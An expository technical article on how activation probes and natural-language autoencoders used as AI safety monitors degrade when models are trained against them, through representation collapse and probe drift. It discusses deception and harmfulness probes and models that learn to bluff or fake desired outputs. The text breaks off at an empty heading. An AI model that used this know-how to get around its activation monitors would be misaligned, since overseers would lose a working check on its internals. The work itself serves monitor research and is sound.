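# Representation collapse and probe drift in models trained on explanation, reconstruction or probe objectives

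## Activations, probes and explanations scored by reconstruction

Researchers study a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, using small classifiers called probes or other language models that translate the activations into English. Each tool fits the model as it was when the tool was built. If training then changes the model, the information may disappear from the activations (representation collapse), or it may survive in a different form that the old tool misreads (probe drift). The danger is most direct when training rewards the model based on the tool's output, which several groups have tried since 2024.

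### Activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, using the text up to that point. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. It depends on the text $x$ and on the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, so we write it as $h_\theta(x)$. If the model is trained further, the same text will produce a different activation.

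Reading activations requires choosing a layer and a position, together called the tap. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take a layer from the middle of the model and read every token of the prompt. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of models that learn to bluff during training, uses only the last token of the prompt, at whichever layer gave the best accuracy on held-out examples. The choice of position limits what anyone can find, because these models process text from left to right. An activation at the fortieth token can't hold a fact that the text first mentions at the fiftieth, unless the model could have guessed it.

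### Linear probes

Suppose a company wants to know whether a prompt asks for help with something harmful. It collects labelled examples: *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses 2,000 harmful prompts and 2,000 benign ones for each probe. It runs them through the model, saves the activations, and looks for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that the score

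$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

comes out positive for harmful prompts and negative for benign ones. The usual way to find them is to minimise the logistic loss, which *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, writes as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, s(h_i)}\right), \qquad y_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

The loss is small when the score has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it grows roughly in proportion to the magnitude when the sign is wrong. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The part of the activation perpendicular to $w$ does not affect the score.

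A monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that do. AUC, the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

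An invented example shows how a probe's recall at a fixed threshold can fall while its AUC stays the same. Three harmful prompts score 3, 2 and 0.5, and four benign ones score 1, 0, −1 and −2. A threshold of 1.5 catches two of the three harmful prompts with no false alarms. The harmful prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve harmful–benign pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. If every score drops by 2, the ranking and the AUC don't change, but no prompt clears 1.5 and recall falls to zero. For a probe carried over from an earlier version of a model, *Honesty Is a Race* therefore reports both the AUC and the accuracy at the original threshold.

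The most useful metric for a deployed monitor is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. An engineer sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of benign prompts exceed it, then measures what fraction of harmful prompts do. At that rate, a service receiving a million benign prompts a day would have ten thousand false alarms. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of both error rates, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. A high AUC doesn't establish which feature the probe detects. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AUC of 0.998 did not establish that a monitor was identifying malicious content, since a probe can separate two sets of prompts by some incidental feature of how people wrote them.

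Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. A company could have a second language model read every conversation, but if that model were comparably capable, this might double the cost. A linear probe uses activations the first model has already computed, and adds only one weighted sum per token. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers, and that their findings informed the probes that now screen Google's Gemini for cyberattack requests. Researchers also hope that activations will reveal things missing from the output, such as deception the model never puts into words.

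A frozen probe is one that was fitted on an earlier version of the model and hasn't changed since, while a fresh probe is fitted with labels on the current version. Information is decodable if a fresh linear probe can recover it. Information can be present without being decodable, because a network may store a fact in a form that no single direction $w$ picks out.

### Natural-language autoencoders

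A probe detects one property, and someone has to choose that property and label examples of it beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method, developed at Anthropic, that requires neither step. One model, the verbalizer, translates an activation from the model under study, called the target model, into a few short paragraphs of English. The translation is judged by whether a second model, the reconstructor, can turn it back into the activation.

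Both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token in the middle. The method rescales the activation and inserts it where the placeholder's own vector would normally go, and the verbalizer then generates an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is the target model cut off after the layer of the tap. It processes the explanation, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its final vector into an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. With $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training aims at

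$$\min_{V,\,R}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between the activation and what comes back.

Plain copies of the target model can't do this. They have never received an activation from one of their own later layers in place of an input word, and the verbalizer at first produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started with a warm-up stage. They cut text snippets off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be attending to there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

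The verbalizer and reconstructor are then trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activation from the text. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it samples its words, and an error signal can't pass back through a sampled word. In the version for open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, each explanation's reward is its negative reconstruction error, and the update makes the better ones more likely. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, helps keep the text readable. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, and reading each activation afterwards requires generating hundreds of tokens. The method is therefore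 suited to studying a few transcripts closely, while probes remain the tool for monitoring traffic.

Two scores for the round trip are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, starts from the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Activations from unrelated texts may point in somewhat similar directions anyway, so he measures the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations, calls it the floor, and rescales:

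$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

Mismatched pairs then score 0 on average and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. With a floor of 0.2, a raw cosine of 0.84 becomes 0.8. Training on squared distance is closely related to training on cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(\hat h, h)$, so reducing the distance raises the cosine. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even related to the activation's content.

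### Training the reader and training the target model

Throughout this procedure the target model does not change. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as a frozen copy from which the researchers extract activations. The same holds for a probe during fitting. Call the adjustable numbers of the reading tool $\psi$, whether they are the $w$ and $b$ of a probe or the weights of a verbalizer and reconstructor. Training the reader means

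$$\min_{\psi}\ \mathcal{L}(\psi,\, h_\theta(x)) \quad \text{with } \theta \text{ fixed.}$$

The activation is fixed input data. A reader trained this way may be inaccurate, and a verbalizer may invent things, but neither can remove a fact from the activation. Researchers can later build a better tool and apply it to the same vectors.

Training the target model means letting the optimiser change $\theta$. By the chain rule,

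$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta},$$

so a loss computed from the tool's output now pushes on the activation itself. The same loss can fall because the model has come to behave as its trainers wished, or because its activations have moved to wherever the tool gives a good score. The training curve looks alike in both cases.

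This can happen even when the gradient doesn't pass through the tool. Some projects use a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning or to label which of two answers is preferred, and training on either signal changes $\theta$. Ordinary fine-tuning with no interpretability tool in the loss also changes $\theta$. It doesn't target the tool, but it still changes the activations that a frozen probe takes as input.

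### Three objectives that reach the target model

A reconstruction pull adds to normal training a term that draws the activation toward the version of it that comes back from the reading tool. Dingeto describes the idea in words, with a strength $\lambda$, and gives no formula; with squared distance as the measure, one can write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - \hat h \rVert^2,$$

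where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The difference $h - \hat h$ is whatever the tool failed to recover. If training could shrink it to nothing, the hope goes, then what the tool recovers and what the model computes with would agree, and no part of the state at the tap would escape the tool.

A probe penalty charges the model for activations that a probe classifies as bad. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen, uses probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. For a single linear probe its objective is

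$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\ 1 + w \cdot h_\theta(x_t) + b\right) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of answers that the current model has generated. A token with a probe score of 2 costs 3, one with a score of −0.5 costs 0.5, and a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. The KL term holds the model's predictions on harmless material close to those of the original, so that it doesn't forget how to be useful. The probe stays fixed during each update of the model, but the trainers may refit it between updates or leave it frozen throughout.

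Training on outputs rewards answers that look right, and a capable model might learn to produce them during training without acquiring the intended behaviour. Proponents of such a penalty hope that the behaviour is harder to fake in the model's internals. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, adds that some goals may be much easier to specify using internals, for example that a model did something for the right reasons and not because it was being watched. He also gives the main objection, which is that interpretability is more valuable as a test kept out of training, and that training a model against its lie detector may leave its overseers without a working one. He replies that nobody yet knows how fragile the tools are, and that researchers should find out.

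Auxiliary heads are small linear predictors that read the activation at the tap and train together with the target model. Dingeto calls his version RECAP, for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. With $\phi$ for the parameters of the heads, $y$ for the facts they have to predict and $\gamma$ for the weight of the extra term, it reads

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(\phi;\ h_\theta(x),\, y).$$

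Dingeto uses "designated content" to mean a chosen set of facts that come from outside the model. In his synthetic stories, they are details such as the character's name or the object she carries. In ordinary text, they are things a simple program can check, such as whether a certain word occurred in the last 64 tokens. The aim is to keep these facts decodable, so that an auditor who doubts an explanation can fit a new probe and check the claim against the activation.

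A head and a linear probe both compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but the head's loss and the penalty on the probe's score reward nearly opposite things. The head's loss falls when its output matches the fact, whatever that fact is, so it rewards the model for keeping the cases distinct. The penalty falls whenever the probe's score drops, whether or not the answer was harmful. The reconstruction pull uses no outside fact, since its target $\hat h$ is computed from the same activation it pulls on.

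## What a fall in probe accuracy can mean

Suppose a frozen probe had an AUC of 0.95 on the model it came from. After further training, the same probe scores the same test texts with an AUC of only 0.60. Fitting a fresh probe shows how much of the fall is collapse and how much is drift. If the fresh probe reaches 0.80, the fall of 0.35 splits into two parts:

$$0.95 - 0.60 = \underbrace{(0.95 - 0.80)}_{\text{collapse}} + \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.60)}_{\text{drift}}.$$

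Refitting the probe can recover the 0.20 loss, but not the 0.15 loss. One training run can cause both kinds of loss. To define them exactly, we have to define "information", which refers to three different quantities here.

### Information present, usable and read

The broadest of the three is Shannon's mutual information between the activation $h$ and the fact of interest $Y$:

$$I(h;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

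$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before anyone looks at the activation $h$, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds. $H(Y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who has the activation and unlimited computing power. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) proposed that probing should estimate the difference between the two, which is the information $h$ carries about $Y$. No probe can predict $Y$ better than the unlimited observer, so a successful probe sets a lower bound on this information, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent.

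In a language model, the Shannon information an activation carries about its prompt almost never falls. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard transformers almost surely give every prompt a different last-token activation, and that gradient training preserves this. The activation therefore determines the prompt, along with every fact that follows from it. They also found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof assumes exact real numbers, whereas actual activations have finite precision. The proof also covers training on the next-token loss and doesn't consider a reconstruction pull. Even with these limits, we would rarely see collapse if it meant a loss of Shannon information.

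Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer instead. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense it contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use any of it. They fix a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, called a predictive family, and define usable information as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right].$$

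Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct answer given $h$, and the infimum corresponds to the best predictor in the family. The term with $\varnothing$ is the same quantity for predictors that don't receive the activation. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the formula reduces to Shannon's. Processing can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does and a neural network layer can. Usable information is also much easier to estimate from samples when the family is simple.

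Usable information can be zero even when Shannon information is not. Suppose an activation has two entries, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the fact to be predicted is whether they are equal. The activation carries 1 bit of Shannon information about this fact. The usable information for linear probes is zero because no weighted sum of the entries helps to predict the answer. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the product of the entries, which gives the answer, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit.

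The narrowest quantity is what one fixed probe $f_0$ reads. With a yes-or-no fact and linear probes as the family,

$$H(Y) - \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f_0[h](Y)\right] \ \le\ I_{\text{linear}}(h \to Y) \ \le\ I(h;Y).$$

The left-hand side can be negative. If a frozen probe gives 90% probability to the wrong answer every time, its log loss is 3.3 bits per text, against 1 bit for guessing at even odds. Usable information can't go below zero, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the activation, but a frozen probe is fixed and can't be replaced by one of them.

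### Collapse and drift defined

For the same texts at the same tap, $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the activations before and after training. The probe family $\mathcal V$ is the set of linear probes unless stated otherwise.

- Collapse is a substantial fall in usable information: $I_{\mathcal V}(h_{\text{new}} \to Y)$ is well below $I_{\mathcal V}(h_{\text{old}} \to Y)$.
- Drift is a fall in what the frozen probe reads while $I_{\mathcal V}$ stays about the same.

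Both definitions compare two versions of a model on a fixed question. If $Y$ describes the model's own conduct, such as whether it is lying, the labels have to come from the new model's answers. If the new model has stopped lying, a deception probe's low scores on those answers are correct.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) gives an example of nearly pure drift. Fine-tuning two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, often reduced the performance of frozen safety probes. Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance across the 42 combinations of settings checked.

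Machine-learning papers also use "representation collapse" for two broader failures. In complete collapse, a network maps every input to the same vector, so the vectors carry no information about the input. Complete collapse is a known risk in self-supervised methods that reward a network for giving matching outputs to two versions of an image, since a constant output always matches. In dimensional collapse, the vectors still differ but occupy fewer dimensions than are available, so information that depended on the missing dimensions is lost.

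Collapse here is content-specific, meaning that it concerns one named fact or set of facts. A model could lose the single direction that carried a fact, out of 768 dimensions in a small model such as Pythia-160M, with hardly any change in the overall spread of its activations. Dingeto cites the self-supervised literature as a parallel for what his reconstruction pull did, but in his runs the model predicted text as well as before while particular facts stopped being decodable. A check for complete or dimensional collapse could miss this kind of loss.

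### What four probes can tell apart

Two other probes are useful besides the frozen probe and the fresh linear one. A realigned probe is the frozen probe applied after mapping new activations back to the old coordinates. Researchers fit this map on pairs of old and new activations, without labels. A fresh nonlinear probe is a small neural network trained with labels on the new activations. In the table, "works" means roughly as accurate as before training.

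| Frozen | Realigned | Fresh linear | Fresh nonlinear | What the pattern implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | works | No loss of this content at this tap. The alarm threshold may still need adjusting. |
| fails | works | works | works | Drift that a label-free map can undo. |
| fails | fails | works | works | Drift that this map missed. It may be too simple, or fitted on unrepresentative texts. |
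| fails | fails | fails | works | Collapse for linear probes. The content survives in nonlinear form, or the nonlinear probe has learned the task by itself. |
| fails | fails | fails | fails | Collapse for both families. A stronger reader might still succeed. |
| either | works | fails | either | A faulty measurement, usually too few labels for the fresh probe. |

The last row follows from a line of algebra. If the map is $h \mapsto Ah + a$, the realigned probe computes

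$$w \cdot (Ah + a) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h + (w \cdot a + b),$$

which is another linear probe. The best linear probe on the new activations must do at least as well. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the general point that a fixed predictor plus the maps allowed in front of it is itself a predictive family. With affine maps, that family lies inside the linear one. The same reasoning covers a frozen linear probe that beats a fresh one.

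When only the nonlinear probe works, the content is still present but no longer linearly decodable. The invented two-entry activation would behave this way if training had removed a third entry that contained the answer directly. A study that fits only linear probes can't distinguish this from a loss of the content itself. Under Dingeto's reconstruction pull, even freshly retrained linear probes fail, which shows that the content is no longer linearly decodable. His claim that the information itself is gone is a further inference.

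### A probe that learns the task from the text

An activation keeps much information about the words in the text, so a probe with enough labelled examples may solve its task from those words, whether or not the model itself distinguishes the categories being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

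On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was much better at memorising but barely better at grammar. With a hidden layer of 10 units, it scored 97.2% on the real task and 80.6% on the control. If only a nonlinear probe works after training, a sensible check is to repeat the fit with a very small hidden layer and a control task.

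Two sets of activations can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but those on the second layer were more selective by 5.4 points. Similarly, newly trained probes could score about equally on an old and a new version of one model while relying more on word identity in one of them.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning the task and extracting information from the activation. They argue that the two are the same in Shannon's terms, so researchers should use the best probe available. As a control, they keep the labels but degrade the activation, for instance to the identity of the word alone, and measure how much information the full activation adds. For part-of-speech tags, activations from the language model BERT beat such a control in only five of eleven languages.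 *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that controls that degrade the activation are equivalent to controls that change the labels, provided that both are randomised.

Control tasks can also be misleading. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags. By that measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Random tags still depend on word identity, which activations encode, so a high control score isn't necessarily due to the probe itself.

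Pimentel and colleagues are right about Shannon information, but an auditor looking for collapse only needs to know whether the distinction is still easy to extract. A deliberately limited probe suits that question, and its controls should test for the shortcut it is likely to use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching a hidden state into a model will succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in AUC on one model and 0.26 on another.

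For text classification, the obvious control is a classifier that doesn't use the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether open models represent the difference between human-written and AI-written German texts. On short chat messages, probes at two thirds of the models' depth had a median sensitivity equivalent to an AUC of about 0.83. A classifier using only word frequencies reached about 0.89.

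A probe that learns authorship from the words in the text can hide a collapse, though this problem is distinct from both collapse and drift. Training could erase the model's own representation of authorship, and a newly trained probe would still score well as long as the activation retained enough information about the vocabulary.

### Rotation and shrinkage

Suppose training rotates every activation, so that $h_{\text{new}} = Q h_{\text{old}}$ with $Q$ a rotation matrix. A fresh probe with weights $Qw$ gives the same scores as before, because $Qw \cdot Qh = w \cdot h$. No usable information is lost, so any fall in the frozen probe's accuracy is entirely drift. The size of the fall depends on the angle of rotation. If the rotation reverses the probe's direction, an AUC of 0.95 becomes 0.05, and the probe usually ranks harmless prompts above harmful ones.

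Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common general measure of similarity between two sets of activations, ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, as Almudévar and Ortega note. Two models can therefore have a perfect CKA score even when a frozen probe trained on the first fails on the second.

Shrinkage is harder to classify. Suppose training multiplies the component of every activation along $w$ by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The frozen probe's scores are compressed but keep their order, so its AUC doesn't change, although recall at the old threshold may fall to zero. A fresh probe compensates with weights ten times as large. Under exact arithmetic, with no limit on the weights, the representation hasn't collapsed and only the threshold has drifted.

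If the signal shrinks and the noise doesn't, the probe separates the classes less well, and rescaling can't fix it. The network is deterministic, so "noise" here mostly means variation along the probe's direction caused by other content in the text. Suppose harmful prompts average +1 and benign ones −1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5, which gives an AUC of 0.998. If the averages shrink to ±0.1 and the noise stays at 0.5, the AUC falls to 0.61. If a linear probe can't cancel the noise using other directions, this is collapse, even though the two averages still differ.

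A limit on the probe's weights has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues prove one of their estimation guarantees for linear predictors whose weights have a norm of at most 1, and for these predictors, shrinking the representation is enough to reduce usable information. Dingeto fitted his probes on Pythia-160M with a fixed penalty on large weights, a softer version of the same limit. Whether shrinkage counts as collapse therefore depends partly on how the researcher fits the fresh probe.

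### Content that has moved or that the model ignores

Training may also shift content to another layer or token. A fresh probe at the original tap then fails, which counts as collapse at that tap even though the model has lost nothing. Claims of collapse should therefore name the layer and position. Laubrock copied hidden states between versions of a model from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, to find which states accounted for the change in answers. From the middle layers onward, the change came from states at positions after the text, not from those of the text itself. In such a model, a probe on the text could miss a change that a probe on the following question would detect.

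Decodable content may also have no effect on the model's output. Dingeto notes that replacing activations at the tap of his specially trained model barely changed its behaviour (about 0.003), although probes could read the designated content there. Laubrock found a wider gap on newspaper texts. The median probe reached an AUC of about 0.97, but when asked directly who had written the texts, the post-trained Qwen3 8B ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, with an AUC of about 0.24. The content is there and a linear probe can read it, so this is neither collapse nor drift. If training makes a model stop using a fact that stays decodable, all four probes in the table keep working. One could detect the change only by intervening on the activation and checking the output.

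Finally, a probe can fail on a model that hasn't changed. When Laubrock applied probes trained on newspaper texts to the chat messages, using the same models, the probes tended to rank the messages in the wrong order, with a median AUC of about 0.37 on two Gemma models. Features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. If a company updated its model just as its users changed their habits, it would see a similar fall, and would need to run the old model on the new traffic to find out which change caused it.

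## How pulling activations toward their own reconstruction removes information

The clearest report of collapse in a language model comes from Dingeto's experiments with the reconstruction pull, $\lambda\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. A short calculation under a few assumptions can explain why the pull could remove information from the activations, but the experimental evidence is much weaker.

### What the explanation leaves out

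The reconstructor receives only the explanation $z$, so two activations with the same explanation get the same reconstruction. Suppose Mia carries a compass through a forest in one story and a mirror in another, and the verbalizer describes both as a story about Mia in a forest. A reconstructor trained on squared error minimizes its loss by returning the average of all activations that share an explanation, $\hat h = \mathbb E[h \mid z]$, which here lies between the compass activation and the mirror activation. Dingeto describes the reconstruction as a lossy projection of the activation.

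With this ideal reconstructor, the spread of the activations around their overall average $\bar h$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert \hat h-\bar h\rVert^2}_{\text{between explanations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}_{\text{within one explanation}}.$$

The pull penalises only differences between activations that share an explanation. It moves the compass and mirror activations toward each other because the explanation doesn't distinguish them.

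The difference will disappear unless the next-token loss, the only other term in the objective, preserves it. Removing the difference raises that loss only if the model's predictions depend on it at the tap, and often they don't. If a later sentence mentions the compass again, a transformer can attend to the position where the story first named it, so the model's predictions may not depend on the copy at the tap.

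Another of Dingeto's experiments shows that the next-token loss alone can fail to preserve information, even without a pull toward a reconstruction. He first trained Pythia-160M with auxiliary heads, so that a fresh probe could identify the word eight tokens earlier, out of 64 candidates, 99% of the time. He then removed the heads and continued with ordinary next-token training. The accuracy of fresh probes fell to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% by step 2,000, compared with 12–15% on a control model that never had the heads. He made only one run per condition.

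A difference between activations should therefore shrink when the explanations omit it and no prediction depends on it. Such differences can include facts an auditor may care about, as well as trivia. The shrinking may accelerate if the trainers keep refitting the verbalizer, because a smaller difference accounts for less of the reconstruction error, and the verbalizer receives less reward for mentioning it. Details should survive if the explanations reliably convey them or if the model needs them at the tap for its predictions.

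### A calculation with one component

How much content survives depends on how strongly the next-token loss pushes back. Consider an invented example with a single component $u$ of the activation. Let $u^*$ be the value that suits next-token prediction best, and let $a$ measure how steeply the loss rises as $u$ moves away from it. If the explanations never convey $u$, the reconstruction contains only its average, which we can set to zero. The training loss for this component is then

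$$a(u-u^*)^2 + \lambda u^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$u = \frac{a}{a+\lambda}\,u^*.$$

If $a = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, and $u^*$ averages +1 on texts with some fact and −1 on texts without it, training shrinks these averages to ±0.09. If $u$ also varies around each average with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, a probe on $u$ has an AUC of $\Phi(\sqrt 2\, m/\sigma)$, where $\pm m$ are the averages and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC falls from 0.998 to 0.60. Other strengths of the pull give the following values.

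| Pull strength $\lambda$ | Class averages | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 0.998 |
| 0.01 | ±0.91 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | ±0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1 | ±0.09 | 0.60 |
| 10 | ±0.01 | 0.51 |

These figures assume that the pull shrinks the signal but not the noise. If both shrank by the same factor, a newly trained probe with larger weights would recover the full 0.998. The representation collapses only if the signal shrinks more than the noise.

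This can happen when the other content that causes the noise matters more for prediction. If the next-token loss holds the noise in place with $a = 10$ and the signal with $a = 0.1$, the noise shrinks only to 0.45, and the AUC is 0.61. It can also happen when the explanations convey the other content but not the fact.

The example also predicts a gradual loss as the pull gets stronger, as long as $a$ is above zero. If $a$ is zero, $u$ ends at 0 for any positive $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ affects only how fast it gets there. With very small training steps, $u$ decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

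### The experiment with templated stories

Dingeto tested the pull on small language models that he trained from scratch on 120,000 synthetic stories. The models have 8 layers and 256-dimensional activations, and the tap is at layer 4. Each story fills five slots in a template. The character's name (one of 20), a place (one of 12) and an object (one of 12) come before the tap, and an activity and an ending come after it. Of the first three, only the name appears again after the tap. Because a program fills the slots, the correct answer for every probe is known.

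Facts from the slots became less decodable at every pull strength and from every initialisation tested. Retrained probes also lost accuracy, so the decline was not due to probe drift. Perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, did not change, so an engineer monitoring only text prediction would have missed the decline.

The direction of this result fits the mechanism, but Dingeto reports too little to test it closely. He gives no probe accuracy for any strength, so readers can't tell whether accuracy fell from, say, 90% to 80% or all the way to chance, or compare the drop with the gradual curve from the calculation. His list of ablations gives the range of strengths as 0 to 10 and reports collapse at every setting. A strength of zero means no pull, so that setting is probably just the baseline, loosely described. If the content did disappear at zero, something other than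 the pull removed it. He says that all his claims from the synthetic stories replicate over five seeds, three with this template and two with a second one set in a marketplace, but his run-by-run tally of the main phenomena has no row for collapse.

Separate results for each slot would be the most informative addition. If the explanation above is right, the place and the object should disappear more easily than the name, which the story uses again. The unchanged perplexity suggests that the models still had access to the name. A model without it would have to guess among 20 names, adding $\ln 20 \approx 3$ nats of loss each time the story repeats the name, which is a large increase in a mostly predictable text. But the model could have retrieved the name from its first mention, so perplexity is weak evidence about what information remained at the tap.

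It is also unclear how much of the loss was plain shrinkage. Rescaling each component of the activations to the same spread before fitting the fresh probes would help settle this, because it undoes a uniform shrinkage along a component but can't restore a signal that has become weaker than the noise.

### Networks that match their own output

Dingeto compares his result to complete collapse in computer vision, where some self-supervised methods reward an encoder for giving similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. This is meant to teach the encoder to ignore superficial changes, but an encoder that gives every image the same output also gets the full reward.

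Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that training easily finds this solution and that a small change prevents it. Their network passes one of the two outputs through a small predictor network and compares the result with the other output. A stop-gradient treats that other output as a fixed target, so training can only move the prediction toward the target. With the stop-gradient, a linear classifier on the encoder's representations reached 67.7% accuracy on the thousand categories of ImageNet. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1 and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level.

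To confirm the collapse, they checked the spread of the outputs across images and found that it was zero. Accuracy alone was not enough evidence, because a run that diverges can also end at chance. In another test, they left the predictor at its random starting weights. Accuracy was only 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so training had failed to converge and the encoder had not collapsed.

The stop-gradient didn't prevent collapse when Chen and He removed the predictor, and accuracy was again 0.1%. Their loss uses each of the two outputs in turn as the target for the other. Without a predictor, the combined gradient from the two halves of the loss has the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient, and half the size.

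These remedies do not always prevent collapse. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with a stop-gradient. Training in a continual-learning setting, where the data arrives over time, eliminated the collapse and restored up to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

Collapse can also happen late in training. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained image classifiers in which the vectors representing the class labels were also learnable. The loss in this setup reaches zero if every image and every label map to the same point, whereas a network with fixed labels can't lower its error by collapsing. On two standard image datasets, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling.

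In Yao and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, nothing collapses if the network can classify every example consistently. But a small share of examples that it can't fit is enough to draw the classes slowly together after the early improvement. Combining a stop-gradient with one extra linear layer kept the classes apart in a single run of 200 epochs, though Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses may still occur. Because the decline comes late, anyone who trains activations toward their own reconstruction has reason to refit probes throughout training, not only near the start.

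### Why a stop-gradient would not rescue the pull

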